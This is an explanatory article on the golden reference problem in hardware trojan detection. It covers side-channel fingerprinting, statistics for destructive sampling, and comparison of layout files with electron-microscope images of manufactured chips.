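# The golden reference problem in hardware trojan detection

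## What is a golden reference, and why do detection methods need one?

A hardware trojan is a hidden, malicious change to a chip's circuitry. It may leak a secret key, corrupt a calculation or disable the chip, and it usually lies dormant until a rare condition triggers it. Most detection methods compare measurements or images of a suspect chip with a golden reference, which is something known, or at least believed, to be free of trojans. The reference can be a physical chip, called a golden chip, or it can be a design file, a simulation or a set of measurements.

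A golden reference is hard to get because a buyer who distrusts the factory has the same reason to distrust every chip it makes, including any chip chosen as the reference. The problem is worse for rival states that must rely on the same verification chips, since each may dispute the other's choice of reference.

### From specification to finished die

A chip begins as a written specification of what it should do. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) describes how engineers usually turn that specification into a layout. They write it as code in a hardware description language, and a synthesis program compiles the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Place-and-route software then sets the chip's dimensions, places the gates on a grid as standard cells (ready-made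 layouts of single gates, reused many times across a chip) and runs the wires through metal layers above them. The output is the layout file, a geometric drawing of every layer, usually in the GDSII format.

The designer sends this file to the foundry, the factory that makes chips from a customer's design. The foundry uses the file to make masks, the stencils that carry each layer's pattern onto a silicon wafer. It then processes the wafer into many copies of the chip, called dies, which are then tested and packaged.

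Few designers can avoid this handover. Trippel and colleagues cite an estimate that a leading-edge factory would cost 15 to 20 billion dollars by 2020, which they consider out of reach for most chip companies and for states as well. In their threat model, the designer, the design tools and the final testers can be trusted, but the foundry cannot. Such a foundry can edit the layout file before making the masks, or alter the masks themselves. *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection* (Tehranipoor and Koushanfar, 2010) adds that an attacker could swap infected chips for genuine ones in transit. According to *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Jain, Zhou and Guin), a foundry that runs the production tests knows the test patterns and can design a trojan that none of them will trigger. *Hardware Trojans in Chips* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2020) relays the possibility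 that the tester simply falsifies the results.

A mask prints the same pattern on every die, so one altered mask infects the whole production run. A foundry that wants to infect only some chips needs a second set of masks, which is expensive. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, think that a valuable enough target, such as bank cards or military equipment, would justify the cost.

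To insert a trojan, the attacker has to find empty space on the die for the extra gates, wire them together, and connect them to a wire that matters for security. Enlarging the die would reveal the change, moving existing circuitry risks breaking its timing, and the attacker has to finish within a turnaround of about three months. To measure how much room this leaves, Trippel and colleagues analysed more than 60 layouts of three real designs (a processor, an encryption accelerator and a signal-processing accelerator), protected with the published defences. Some defences did nothing, and the effective ones still left between tens and thousands of distinct ways to insert a known trojan. So a designer cannot count on making the layout tamper-proof and has to examine the manufactured chips.

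### Trigger and payload

Most trojans have a trigger, which determines when the trojan acts, and a payload, which does the harm. A simple trigger is an AND gate whose inputs come from wires that rarely carry a 1. The gate outputs a 1 only when all of these wires carry a 1 at once. An OR gate, serving as the payload, then forces a wrong value onto a wire in the original design. Jain and colleagues call this a combinational trojan. In a sequential trojan, a counter follows the AND gate, so the rare condition must recur many times, or a set period must pass, before the payload activates.

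A hardware trojan doesn't need to be large. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe a processor that King and colleagues built with a hidden backdoor that let an intruder log in as administrator without a password. The extra logic came to less than 1% of the design. A trojan known as A2 doesn't even need a digital counter. Its trigger is a capacitor that gains a little charge each time a neighbouring wire switches and loses it when the wire stops switching. According to Trippel and colleagues, an attacker can charge the capacitor with ordinary, unprivileged software and then take lasting control of the machine.

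Factory testers look for manufacturing faults in the gates of the clean netlist, so even a test set that covers every possible fault in those gates is not guaranteed to detect gates that the netlist does not contain. They also can't try every input to set off the trojan. A circuit with only 65 input bits has about 3.7 × 10^19 input combinations, and testing them all at 100 million per second would take more than 11,000 years.

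### What a dormant trojan gives away

A trojan that never affects a chip's outputs still has physical effects. Its gates leak current even when idle. Parts of its trigger may switch as the surrounding circuit runs, which draws more current and emits radiation, and any gate attached to a wire slows the signals on that wire. Power use, delay and electromagnetic emission are side channels, physical quantities that reveal what a circuit is doing. Attackers have long used them to extract keys from sound chips. Agrawal and colleagues, whom Tehranipoor and Koushanfar credit with the idea, used them to detect trojans. They treated a set of side-channel measurements as a fingerprint of a chip or family of chips, and looked for chips with abnormal fingerprints.

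Clean chips also differ from one another, which makes a small trojan harder to detect. The length of a transistor's channel and the voltage at which it switches (its threshold voltage) vary between chips and across a single chip. These unavoidable differences, called process variation, are substantial. *A Sensor-Assisted Self-Authentication Framework for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Li, Davoodi and Tehranipoor, 2012) simulated a 90-nanometre process in which each gate's channel length and threshold voltage had a standard deviation of 10% of the mean.

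### Detection as a statistical test

Tehranipoor and Koushanfar, summarising Agrawal and colleagues, split a power measurement into four parts. In symbols:

M = C + V + N + T

Here M is the reading, C is the average value for clean chips of this design, V is this chip's deviation from that average due to process variation, N is measurement noise, and T is the trojan's contribution, which is zero in a clean chip. The tester observes only M. The reference supplies C and the spread of V, and the tester uses these to set a threshold above which a chip counts as suspect. The detection rate is the share of infected chips that exceed the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean chips that do.

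Suppose clean chips draw 100 mA on average while running a fixed test program, and the current varies between chips in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 mA. A tester who can accept a 5% false alarm rate sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, at 103.29 mA. If a trojan adds 0.1 mA, infected chips average 100.1 mA with the same spread. The threshold is then 1.595 standard deviations above the infected chips' mean, and about 5.5% of them exceed it, barely more than the 5% that the tester would catch by rejecting one chip in twenty at random. To be caught 95% of the time at the same threshold, the trojan would have to draw about 6.6 mA, roughly a fifteenth of a clean chip's average current.

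(The example also shows why one must keep the two rates apart. Rostami, Koushanfar and Karri, in *A Primer on Hardware Security*, define the detection rate correctly and then equate it with one minus the false positive rate. That would give 95% here, where the true figure is 5.5%.)

Repeating the measurement reduces noise but cannot separate V from T. Suppose the ammeter has a random error of 1 mA. The error differs from reading to reading, so the average of 100 readings of the same chip has an error of only 0.1 mA. But V is a fixed property of the chip and is the same in all 100 readings. The average therefore settles on C + V + T, and the detection rate in the example stays at about 5.5% however many readings the tester takes.

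Measuring a smaller part of the chip helps more. In the lecture slides *Hardware Trojan*, Tehranipoor defines sensitivity as the extra current divided by the original current. For the whole chip above, that is 0.1%. If the tester could isolate a region that draws only 1 mA, the same trojan would raise its current by 10%, and with a spread of 2% in that region, it would stand out by five standard deviations. Several research groups have pursued this by measuring current separately at different power connections. The gain is smaller in practice because random differences between transistors average out less in a small region than across a whole chip. The tester also needs a trustworthy clean value for every region instead of one for the whole chip.

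All this assumes that C is correct. A 1 mA error in the reference affects the test's results more than the 0.1 mA trojan does. If the reference puts the clean average 1 mA too low, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to nearly 13%. If it puts the average 1 mA too high, the test flags fewer than 2% of the chips with the trojan.

An infected reference is worse. The tester takes C + T for the clean value and subtracts it from the readings of infected chips, which also contain C + T. This leaves V + N, the same as for a clean chip measured against a clean reference, so the test flags infected chips only at the 5% false alarm rate, whatever the size of the trojan. The test misses the 6.6 mA trojan as often as the small one, though a clean reference would expose it in 95% of cases. Any clean chips in the batch now look abnormal because they appear to draw too little current.

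### The kinds of reference, and whom each one trusts

A golden reference can come from a physical chip, simulation data or a design file. Jain and colleagues observe that side-channel methods rely on either golden circuits or simulation data, while methods that photograph a chip's layers rely on a trusted layout file. *EVHA* (2022) describes reconstructing a list of gates from the photographs and comparing it with a golden netlist. Ashok and colleagues compare the members of a group with one another, without knowing beforehand which are clean. Tehranipoor suggests treating the specification as golden when a company buys a circuit design from an outside vendor and has no clean version of it.

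| Reference | What the tester compares with it | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Golden chip | Measurements of the suspect chip | The maker of the golden chip, or whoever examined it and declared it clean |
| Layout file | Photographs of the chip's layers | The designer, the suppliers of design tools and standard cells, and everyone who has had custody of the file |
| Netlist | A list of gates recovered from the chip | The designer, the suppliers of the synthesis tools and bought-in circuits, and whoever recovered the list |
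| Simulation | Measurements of the suspect chip | The designer, and whoever supplied the model of the manufacturing process |
| Population of chips | Each chip with the others | No single party, but the attacker must have left enough of the chips clean |
| Specification | The chip's behaviour, or the design's | The author of the specification, who must also have foreseen what the chip should *not* do |

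Simulation has an awkward dependence on the foundry that its row doesn't show. Predicting how much current a design will draw requires information about how the foundry's transistors behave, and the foundry is the natural source of that information. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar therefore treat the models and standard cells used in design as untrusted, even though they trust the companies that write the design software.

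The specification has a different weakness, which is that a chip can meet it fully and still do something else. Tehranipoor contrasts ordinary verification, which looks for unintentional bugs and can use the specification to limit the search, with trojan detection, where the unwanted function could be anything.

Which references can be trusted depends on which parties are suspect. Tehranipoor sorts the cases by whether the vendor of bought-in circuits, the company that assembles the design and the foundry are each trusted, which gives seven combinations with at least one untrusted party. If only the foundry is suspect, the layout file and the netlist can still be trusted. If all three are suspect, as with a chip bought off the shelf, there is almost no trusted reference left. *COVERT* (2026) lists what detection methods usually assume (a golden design, full access to the chip's design, or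 the freedom to modify the design to make checking easier) and finds that the buyer of an off-the-shelf processor has none of these.

### When one maker produces every copy

Li and colleagues write that a golden chip "may not even exist". If someone inserts the trojan in the layout file, or the foundry alters the mask, every chip is infected. Passing even a much harsher test than usual does not prove that a chip is golden, because the trojan's trigger may be an event the test did not cover.

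*Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Analysis*, or *LASCA*, gives two reasons why ordering a few clean copies from a trusted foundry usually doesn't solve the problem. A small production run generally costs too much, and foundries' processes differ so greatly that a chip from one cannot serve as the standard for a chip from another. In the terms used above, the trusted foundry's chip would be clean but have the wrong C.

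Suppose one distrusted foundry makes every copy of a chip and puts the same trojan in each, drawing a constant 0.1 mA. If the design draws 100 mA, the current readings will be the same as those from an honest foundry making a design that draws 100.1 mA. A tester can't distinguish the two cases from these readings, however many chips are measured and however good the ammeter is. Averaging over 10,000 chips whose variations are independent could determine C + T, the design's current plus the trojan's, to within about 0.02 mA. That is precise enough to reveal the trojan to someone who already knows C. But the readings determine only the sum, and comparing the copies with each other can't separate C from T because every copy contains the same trojan.

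To tell the cases apart, the tester needs either knowledge of C from some source other than the foundry's chips, or reason to believe that T is absent from some of the chips, from part of each chip, or during some moments of its operation. Golden-free methods, which need no golden chip, rely on one or the other. Some early methods that claimed to have a golden chip did too, though less visibly. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar report that Wang and colleagues proposed testing several randomly chosen dies exhaustively and accepting them as golden if their results agreed within the expected variation. This is sound only if the attacker infects a random selection of the chips, as Wang and colleagues assumed. If the attacker altered the mask, the dies would agree because they all carried the same trojan. Agrawal and colleagues used a more laborious method, measuring a few chips and then taking them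 apart to see whether they were clean.

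## Can destroying a few chips certify the rest?

Taking a chip apart can show whether it contains a trojan, but it also ruins the chip. In *Trojan Detection Using IC Fingerprinting* (2007), Agrawal and colleagues therefore proposed destroying only a few chips and using measurements to extend the result to the others:

1. The tester draws a few chips from the batch.
2. The tester runs a fixed set of inputs on each of them and records its power use, or another side channel, several times over to average out the measurement noise.
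3. From these recordings the tester computes a fingerprint, which consists of the average reading and the ways in which the chips differ from it.
4. An inspector takes the same chips apart and compares them, layer by layer, with the original masks.
5. If all of them are clean, the tester runs the same inputs on every remaining chip and flags those that do not fit the fingerprint.

The tester has to record measurements before the chips are dismantled, because a dismantled chip no longer runs. If the inspector then finds no trojan, the tester learns that T, the trojan's contribution, was zero in those recordings. The tester can therefore use them to get C, the clean average, and the spread of V, the process variation, from real chips without relying on the foundry's figures for either.

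### Separating a trojan from process variation

With one current reading per chip, the tester can't separate V from T. A power trace helps because it records the current at many moments, and process variation affects them in a regular way. A chip with leaky transistors, for instance, draws too much current at nearly every moment. A trojan draws extra current in a pattern of its own, which depends on when its gates switch.

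Suppose clean chips draw an average of 100 mA at each of two moments, A and B, with a standard deviation of 2 mA. Suppose also that a chip that draws more than average at A exceeds the average by almost the same amount at B, so the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of only 0.02 mA. A trojan that switches only at B adds 0.1 mA there. This is a twentieth of the standard deviation at B but five times the standard deviation of the difference, so the tester should look at the difference.

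Agrawal and colleagues used the Karhunen-Loève expansion, which finds such combinations in traces with far more than two moments. For traces recorded at separate moments, it amounts to principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique. A computer takes the traces of the clean chips and calculates their average, m, and their covariance matrix, a table of how strongly the readings at each pair of moments vary together. The eigenvectors of this matrix, u₁, u₂ and so on, are the patterns in which clean chips vary. The eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are the variances of clean chips along those patterns. Any trace x that varies in these ways is then a sum:

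x = m + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + …, where zₖ = uₖ · (x − m)

If a trojan adds a trace t to the chip's own trace, each zₖ shifts by uₖ · t. The tester focuses on the patterns in which clean chips hardly vary and flags a chip whose zₖ is many times √λₖ.

The method fails if the trojan's current follows the same pattern as process variation. In the example, a trojan that drew 0.1 mA at both moments would cancel out of the difference. It also needs enough clean chips. Ten chips can reveal at most nine patterns of variation, however long the traces are, and an eleventh clean chip may vary in a way that none of the ten did. The tester could mistake that variation for a trojan.

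### What the researchers simulated

Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea with power simulations and no physical chips. According to Jin and Makris, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, they inserted several types of trojan into circuits for RSA, an encryption algorithm, and imitated process variation by randomly altering the libraries of standard cells. UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of course slides from the University of New Mexico, gives three levels of variation: ±2%, ±5% and ±7.5%. Some of the trojans had a counter as their trigger, and others had a comparator that waits for a particular value. The smallest took up 0.01% of the circuit. (The two accounts disagree about the largest, which was 1.4% according to Jin and Makris and 10% according to the slides.)

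Agrawal and colleagues report that they could detect trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the main circuit, or 0.1% to 0.01% of its size. They add that finding still smaller ones in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to chip design. This is a serious limitation because 0.01% of a 100-million-transistor chip is 10,000 transistors, while a trojan of four simple gates needs about 16. Jin and Makris conclude that the method works when the trojan is fairly large and process variation fairly low.

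The simulation also left out the inspection. The researchers knew which circuits were clean because they had put no trojan in them, so the results concern only the fingerprint. The way they modelled process variation may also have made trojans easier to detect. A cell library has one entry for each type of gate, so altering an entry shifts every copy of that gate on a simulated chip together. On a real chip, neighbouring copies of the same gate also differ from each other, so process variation can follow many more patterns.

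Jin and Makris used the same procedure but measured delay instead of power, since a trojan that hardly changes a chip's total current can noticeably slow the one path it sits on. They simulated a circuit for DES, an older encryption standard, with delays varying by up to ±7.5%, and recorded 10,432 path delays per chip. They detected every chip in which a four-gate comparator altered a signal, even though the comparator made up only 0.13% of the circuit. The method did less well against a 24-gate counter, which read a signal without altering it and so slowed the path less.

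They simulated 990 chips to establish what clean ones look like. With physical chips, their procedure would require an inspector to take all 990 apart. Hu, Nowroz and colleagues, in *High-Sensitivity Hardware Trojan Detection Using Multimodal Characterization*, used 1,000 simulated clean chips for a fingerprint based on heat maps. Both numbers are far larger than "a few", and a buyer who needs only a few thousand chips would lose a large part of the order by destroying that many.

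### How many chips to destroy

Suppose that a share f of the batch is infected, that the inspector destroys n chips drawn at random, and that imaging has sensitivity s, meaning that it reveals the trojan in a share s of the infected chips it examines. Each chip drawn then has a probability of s × f of being infected and recognised as such, and a probability of 1 − sf of raising no alarm. If the batch is much larger than the sample, the draws are almost independent of one another, so the chance of missing every infected chip is about

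(1 − sf)^n

If 1% of the chips are infected and imaging is perfect, the chance of finding no infected chip among 300 destroyed is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If imaging recognises only 90% of infected chips, the chance rises to 0.991^300, or about 7%. The increase is small because making imaging 10% less sensitive has about the same effect as making the sample 10% smaller.

The share of infected chips matters far more. If one chip in 10,000 is infected, 300 samples catch it only 3% of the time.

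| Share of chips infected | Chance that 300 samples reveal it, s = 1 | The same, s = 0.9 | Samples needed for a 95% chance, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 93% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 24% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 3% | about 30,000 |

The values in the last column are close to 3 divided by f and are calculated for a very large batch. For smaller batches, the tester has to account for each destroyed chip leaving fewer to draw from. If a batch of 10,000 contains one infected chip, the chance of drawing it equals the share of the batch destroyed, so a 95% chance requires destroying 9,500 chips.

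Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015), in *TPAD*, make the same calculation for a detection probability of 99%. They find that the tester must destroy 8% of a batch of 100,000 with 50 infected chips, 58% of a batch of 10,000 with 5 infected chips (the same infection rate), and 99% of a batch of 10,000 with only 1. The first two figures are slightly low, since reaching 99% requires destroying nearly 9% and 60%. At the same infection rate, the tester must destroy a larger share of a smaller batch, which is a problem for buyers of specialised chips, who tend to order few.

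After 300 clean inspections, the buyer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the batch is infected. In a batch of 10,000, that still allows for about 100 infected chips among the remaining 9,700, and the inspections don't show whether any particular one is clean.

Random sampling is better suited to choosing which chips to test than to choosing which outputs to check. In a mailing-list exchange, *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, Metzger (2008) rejected a suggestion that testing about 5% of chips and outputs would be enough, because sampling theory assumes that faults are independent and randomly distributed, and an attacker violates both assumptions. The objection is right about outputs, since an attacker can choose a trigger that random inputs will almost never produce. It is weaker for chips, because the formula requires only that the draw be random. If the buyer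 draws the sample after delivery, by a method the attacker can't predict or influence, it makes no difference whether the infected chips come from one wafer or a hundred. An attacker can still defeat the draw by supplying the samples separately or swapping chips afterwards, so when buyer and maker are rivals they also have to settle who draws.

### Altered masks and selective insertion

If the attacker alters the mask, every chip made from it carries the trojan, so f is 1 and destroying a single chip is enough, provided that imaging can reveal the change. Wu and colleagues call destructive methods ideal for trojans that affect all or most of a batch. Destroying even one or two chips from each batch therefore forces an attacker to keep f low, which requires paying for a second set of masks.

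For altered masks, though, the formula can underestimate the chance of missing a trojan when imaging is imperfect, because it assumes that each inspection is independent. If s is 0.9 because inspectors are occasionally careless, inspecting three infected chips reduces the chance of missing the trojan to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But s may be 0.9 because the equipment can't detect one kind of trojan in ten. Every chip from an altered mask carries the same trojan, so if the equipment misses it in one chip, it will miss it in all of them. Inspecting more chips then leaves the chance of a miss at 10%.

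Wu and colleagues expect destructive tests to catch trojans inserted by malicious design software, because these will probably be in every chip. But the software would also have put the trojan in the layout file, so an inspector who compares the chip with that file will find that they match. Wu and colleagues also consider a toolmaker with close ties to a foundry, which might arrange for a limited number of infected chips to be made alongside clean ones.

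### Chips that nobody took apart

Tehranipoor and Koushanfar point out that taking some chips apart doesn't guarantee that the others are clean, especially if the attacker infected only a portion of them. The fingerprint is meant to catch the infected chips in that case. If only a few chips are infected, the samples are probably clean, and the infected chips' fingerprints should differ from theirs. If the attacker infected every chip, the inspector should find the trojan when taking the samples apart.

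How well this works depends almost entirely on the size of the trojan's signal. Suppose one chip in a batch of 10,000 is infected, the inspector destroys 300, and the tester measures the other 9,700 with a false alarm rate of 5%. With one current reading per chip and the same 2 mA spread as before, the measurement catches a 6.6 mA trojan 95% of the time and a 0.1 mA trojan 5.5% of the time. Sampling alone would catch either trojan 3% of the time, so adding it to the measurement leaves detection of the larger trojan at about 95% and raises detection of the smaller one only to about 8%. Projecting full traces onto the right patterns can improve these rates, but only for trojans whose current varies differently from that of clean chips.

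In either case the tester also flags about 485 clean chips. Throwing away every flagged chip is expensive, but these are the obvious ones to take apart next. If the first sample missed the infected chip, the flagged group contains it 95% of the time with the larger trojan, so destroying fewer than 500 more chips would probably expose the attack. Random sampling would require destroying most of the batch for the same chance of finding it.

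More process variation makes the fingerprint less useful. When Hu and colleagues raised the simulated variation in gate dimensions from 20% to 40%, the clean and infected chips, which had been distinct, began to overlap. Their trojans drew 0.05% to 0.2% of the chip's power, while the modelled variation changed total power by 0.5% to 3% in either direction.

The fingerprint also depends on the inspection. Hu and colleagues note that Agrawal and colleagues' method assumes a trojan-free fingerprint. One overlooked infected chip among 300 would barely shift the average. But if the equipment can't detect a change to the masks, the fingerprint will include the trojan, and the remaining chips will match it.

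### A second run at a trusted foundry

A buyer could avoid destroying chips by having a trusted foundry make a few golden ones. In the United States, the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, formally accredits suppliers as trusted. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence gained from assessing the people and processes that make a chip. Accredited suppliers must provide a chain of custody and prevent tampering, and Pentagon rules require custom military chips to come from them. Accreditation is a judgement about the supplier, so a buyer who relies on it trusts the chips without having looked inside them.

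Some accredited foundries work with rather old processes. SkyWater says that its Minnesota factory first gained accreditation in 2010. Evertiq reports that the company has been bringing a radiation-hardened 90-nanometre process to market with up to 170 million dollars from the Defense Department. According to Electronics360, GlobalFoundries has had a contract to make military chips on a 45-nanometre process at its factory in Malta, New York. When that factory gained accreditation in 2023, DMEA's director said in a GlobalFoundries announcement that this would give the Pentagon the most advanced process for custom chips available from any accredited supplier.

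More advanced options are beginning to appear. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) describes a programme to build production capacity for advanced chips that meet military requirements. In July 2026 Intel completed a pilot programme for its 18A process, one of the most advanced in the world. The pilot had paid Nvidia and others to run test chips, and *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* (James, 2026) describes Intel as ready to make sensitive chips for defence customers. *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program* (Hsiao, 2026) gives the aim as expanding trusted domestic manufacturing. But commercial use by outsiders has barely begun. Intel announced its first outside customer for 18A only in November (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*).

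Even an equally advanced trusted foundry would produce chips with the wrong fingerprint. Engineers build a layout from standard cells designed for one foundry's process, so moving to another foundry generally means making a new layout from different cells. The new chip would compute the same results, so a tester could use it to check the suspect chip's outputs. But its gates and wires would differ, and so would the currents and delays that make up the fingerprint.

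Copies of the same chip can differ measurably when they come from different factories. In *Electronic Forensic Techniques for Manufacturer Attribution*, Helinski, Cole and colleagues had a test chip made at two factories in a 350-nanometre technology. It carried 512 small circuits designed to bring out manufacturing differences (resistors, capacitors and ring oscillators, which are loops of gates whose speed reveals how fast the transistors are). From measurements of 159 chips, a machine-learning program identified the factory with up to 98.7% accuracy. A chip's total current might differ less between factories than these circuits do. Still, a tester can tolerate little variation when looking for a trojan that adds only a fraction of a percent to that current.

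The same program could tell apart two production lots from one of the factories with up to 98.8% accuracy. Since the other factory supplied only one lot, the experiment can't show how much of the difference between factories was a difference between lots. This hardly matters for a golden chip, because either difference would make it a less accurate reference. A buyer who destroys samples from the suspect foundry itself may have to destroy chips from every lot, because a fingerprint taken from one lot may not fit clean chips from the next.

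## Can the design file stand in for a golden chip?

An inspector can certify a batch by destroying samples only if they can tell whether an opened chip is free of trojans. If the buyer distrusts only the foundry, the obvious standard for comparison is the designer's own copy of the layout file, which the foundry cannot alter. The hard part is matching the layout to the physical chip.

### From chip to cells

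The most thorough approach is to recover the whole circuit. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, divides this work into five stages. An operator first removes the package, usually with acid, and then takes off the chip's layers one at a time by etching, polishing or bombarding them with ions. A scanning electron microscope (SEM) photographs each exposed layer in small tiles, because its field of view is much smaller than a chip. Software then stitches the tiles into one picture per layer and aligns the pictures in a stack. Next, it labels the transistors, the wires and the vias, the vertical metal plugs that join layers. Finally, it traces the connections to produce a netlist.

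Mistakes carry over from one stage to the next. A speck of leftover metal can look like a short circuit, and an operator who etches too deep destroys the layer for good. Karadağ and colleagues write that perfect results require several samples of the same chip. (X-ray imaging would spare the chip, but *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) finds no great option for fast in-house imaging at resolutions finer than 500 nanometres.)

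An inspector who has the layout file can take a shortcut. Extra logic needs extra transistors, so the layer to examine first is the one that holds the standard cells. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, photographed only that layer and compared it with the file cell by cell:

1. The cells lie at the bottom of the stack of layers, so the operator approaches from the back. A milling machine opens the package, and a chemical, choline hydroxide, etches away the silicon behind the cells.
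2. The microscope photographs the exposed area in overlapping tiles, and a program stitches them together.
3. A second program reads the position, size and label of every cell from the GDSII file.
4. The software lays the file's coordinates over the picture. A picture taken from behind is a mirror image, so the software has to flip and rotate it. Small stitching errors had also turned the rectangular chip into a slight trapezoid, which the researchers corrected with a perspective transformation.
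5. The software cuts out a picture of each cell and checks whether it fits the label in the file.

The last step differs for gates and filler cells. For a gate, the program compares the picture with a template, a picture of another cell with the same label on the same chip, and flags the gate if the two differ too much. Filler cells pad the gaps between gates and contain no logic. Wherever the file lists one, the program looks for vias, because their presence means that a working gate is there instead.

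The layout file therefore supplies only part of the reference. It shows which cells should be alike, but the inspector has to learn from the silicon what they should look like. If the foundry altered one copy of a gate, that copy would differ from the template, but if it altered every copy in the same way, they would all match. A gate type that occurs only once on the chip has no other copy for comparison.

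### Forty changes to four layout files

Thorben Moos, one of the researchers, had designed four chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured in 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes, so the team had both the chips and their layout files. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the team could not add trojans to finished chips, so they altered the files instead. A "red team" changed ten cells at random positions in each file. In four places it replaced a gate with a filler cell, so that the silicon appeared to contain an extra gate. In the other six it replaced a gate with a different gate of the same size. A "blue team" then had to find the differences.

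| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Extra gates found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped gates found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Cells wrongly flagged | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
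| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and wrongly flagged 517 cells. The table's cell counts add up to 3.4 million. The university's announcement speaks of more than 1.5 million, perhaps because it leaves out the filler cells. (Tupe (2023), in *German Researchers Devise New Method to Detect Manipulations in Chips*, attributes about 500 false alarms to the three larger processes, but 360 of them came from the 28-nanometre chip.)

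Wrongly flagging 517 cells out of 3.4 million is a rate of about 0.015%. But each of the four chips had at least six wrongly flagged cells, so an inspector who rejected chips for a single flagged cell would reject every clean one. Someone therefore has to check the pictures of all 554 flagged cells, of which only about one in fifteen had really changed. That number is manageable, and cleaner samples would reduce it, because debris or dust affected 161 cells. On the 28-nanometre chip, one hair could hide a whole row of cells.

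Photographing the chip takes much longer than analysing the pictures. In the talk *Unlocking Hardware Security*, Walendy, e7p and Becker say that the imaging requires advanced laboratory equipment, while ordinary computers can do the analysis. The microscope needed about 37 hours per square millimetre for the 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, imaging just one layer of a 100-square-millimetre chip would take more than five months.

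### What the experiment could not test

For this kind of comparison, altering the design file is a reasonable substitute for altering the chip. The software looks for places where the two differ, and a change to either produces much the same difference. But the red team made isolated changes at random, whereas an attacker would build a working trojan and choose its cells carefully.

A trojan that needs several changed cells gives the inspector several chances to find it. The blue team missed half of the swapped gates at 28 nanometres. If each swap independently had a 50% chance of being missed, a trojan made of five swaps would escape only 3% of the time. An attacker can improve those odds by using only the swaps that are hardest to see. The sample is also small, so even a method that missed nearly one change in ten would have about a 5% chance of finding all 30 changes at the three larger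 sizes.

The researchers didn't photograph the metal wiring layers for this comparison, so it would miss an attack that left every cell in place but rerouted a wire, for instance to disconnect a security check. To rule this out, the inspector would also have to expose and photograph those layers. Tupe reports that the evaluation covered only the standard-cell area, so a change to a memory or an analogue circuit outside that area would also have gone unnoticed.

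### Using pictures as the reference

Trojan Scanner, an earlier method that Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues describe in *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry*, also photographs chips from the back. An operator thins the silicon to 1 or 2 micrometres so that the electron beam can reach the active regions, which form the transistors. The method requires a golden layout. The researchers had none for their test chip, which came from a smart card, so they used a slow, high-quality photograph instead. They compared it with a fast, noisy photograph into which they had edited several kinds of trojan.

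Their program first aligns the two pictures, filters out noise and reduces them to black and white. It then compares them one small window at a time using the structural similarity index. In its standard form this is

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which measures how closely their light and dark areas match. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the formula stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical windows score 1, and the program marks areas with low scores as suspicious.

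Comparing two photographs is easier than comparing a photograph with the drawing in the layout file, because a drawn rectangle has sharp corners and a manufactured one does not. But a reference photograph is only as trustworthy as the chip it shows, so the tester loses the advantage of the layout file and needs a golden chip again.

Vashistha and colleagues also measured how much longer it takes to get better images. Scanning a die 1.5 millimetres square took between 6 seconds and 265 hours, depending on magnification and how long the beam stayed on each point. University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists an even slower setting that would take almost 31 days for a die of that size. The fastest scans are too blurred to show small changes, so the tester has to choose a setting between the extremes.

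Bao, Forte and Srivastava (2014), in *On Application of One-class SVM to Reverse Engineering-Based Hardware Trojan Detection*, tried to identify the clean chips that other methods assume are available. They used a one-class support vector machine, a program that learns from normal examples and needs no examples of trojans. This is useful because nobody knows what the next trojan will look like. The program describes each small piece of a chip picture with a few numbers, draws a boundary around the values that normal pieces take, and flags any piece outside it. It also learns from the examples how much ordinary irregularity to tolerate.

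The method's weak point is the choice of examples. If they contain the trojan, the program learns to treat it as normal. The examples also have to show the variation in real pictures, but Bao and colleagues tested their method on synthetic pictures that had random noise and lacked the dust and uneven etching of real ones. Vashistha and colleagues add that the method covers changes to the metal layers but not to the doping of transistors.

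### Changes in doping

Doping means adding small amounts of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts. There are two types, and a transistor works only if each part of it has the right one. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) proposed trojans that change only the type of doping in a few existing transistors. For example, an inverter normally outputs the opposite of its input, but with the wrong doping it can output a constant 1, even though every wire and contact still matches the layout file.

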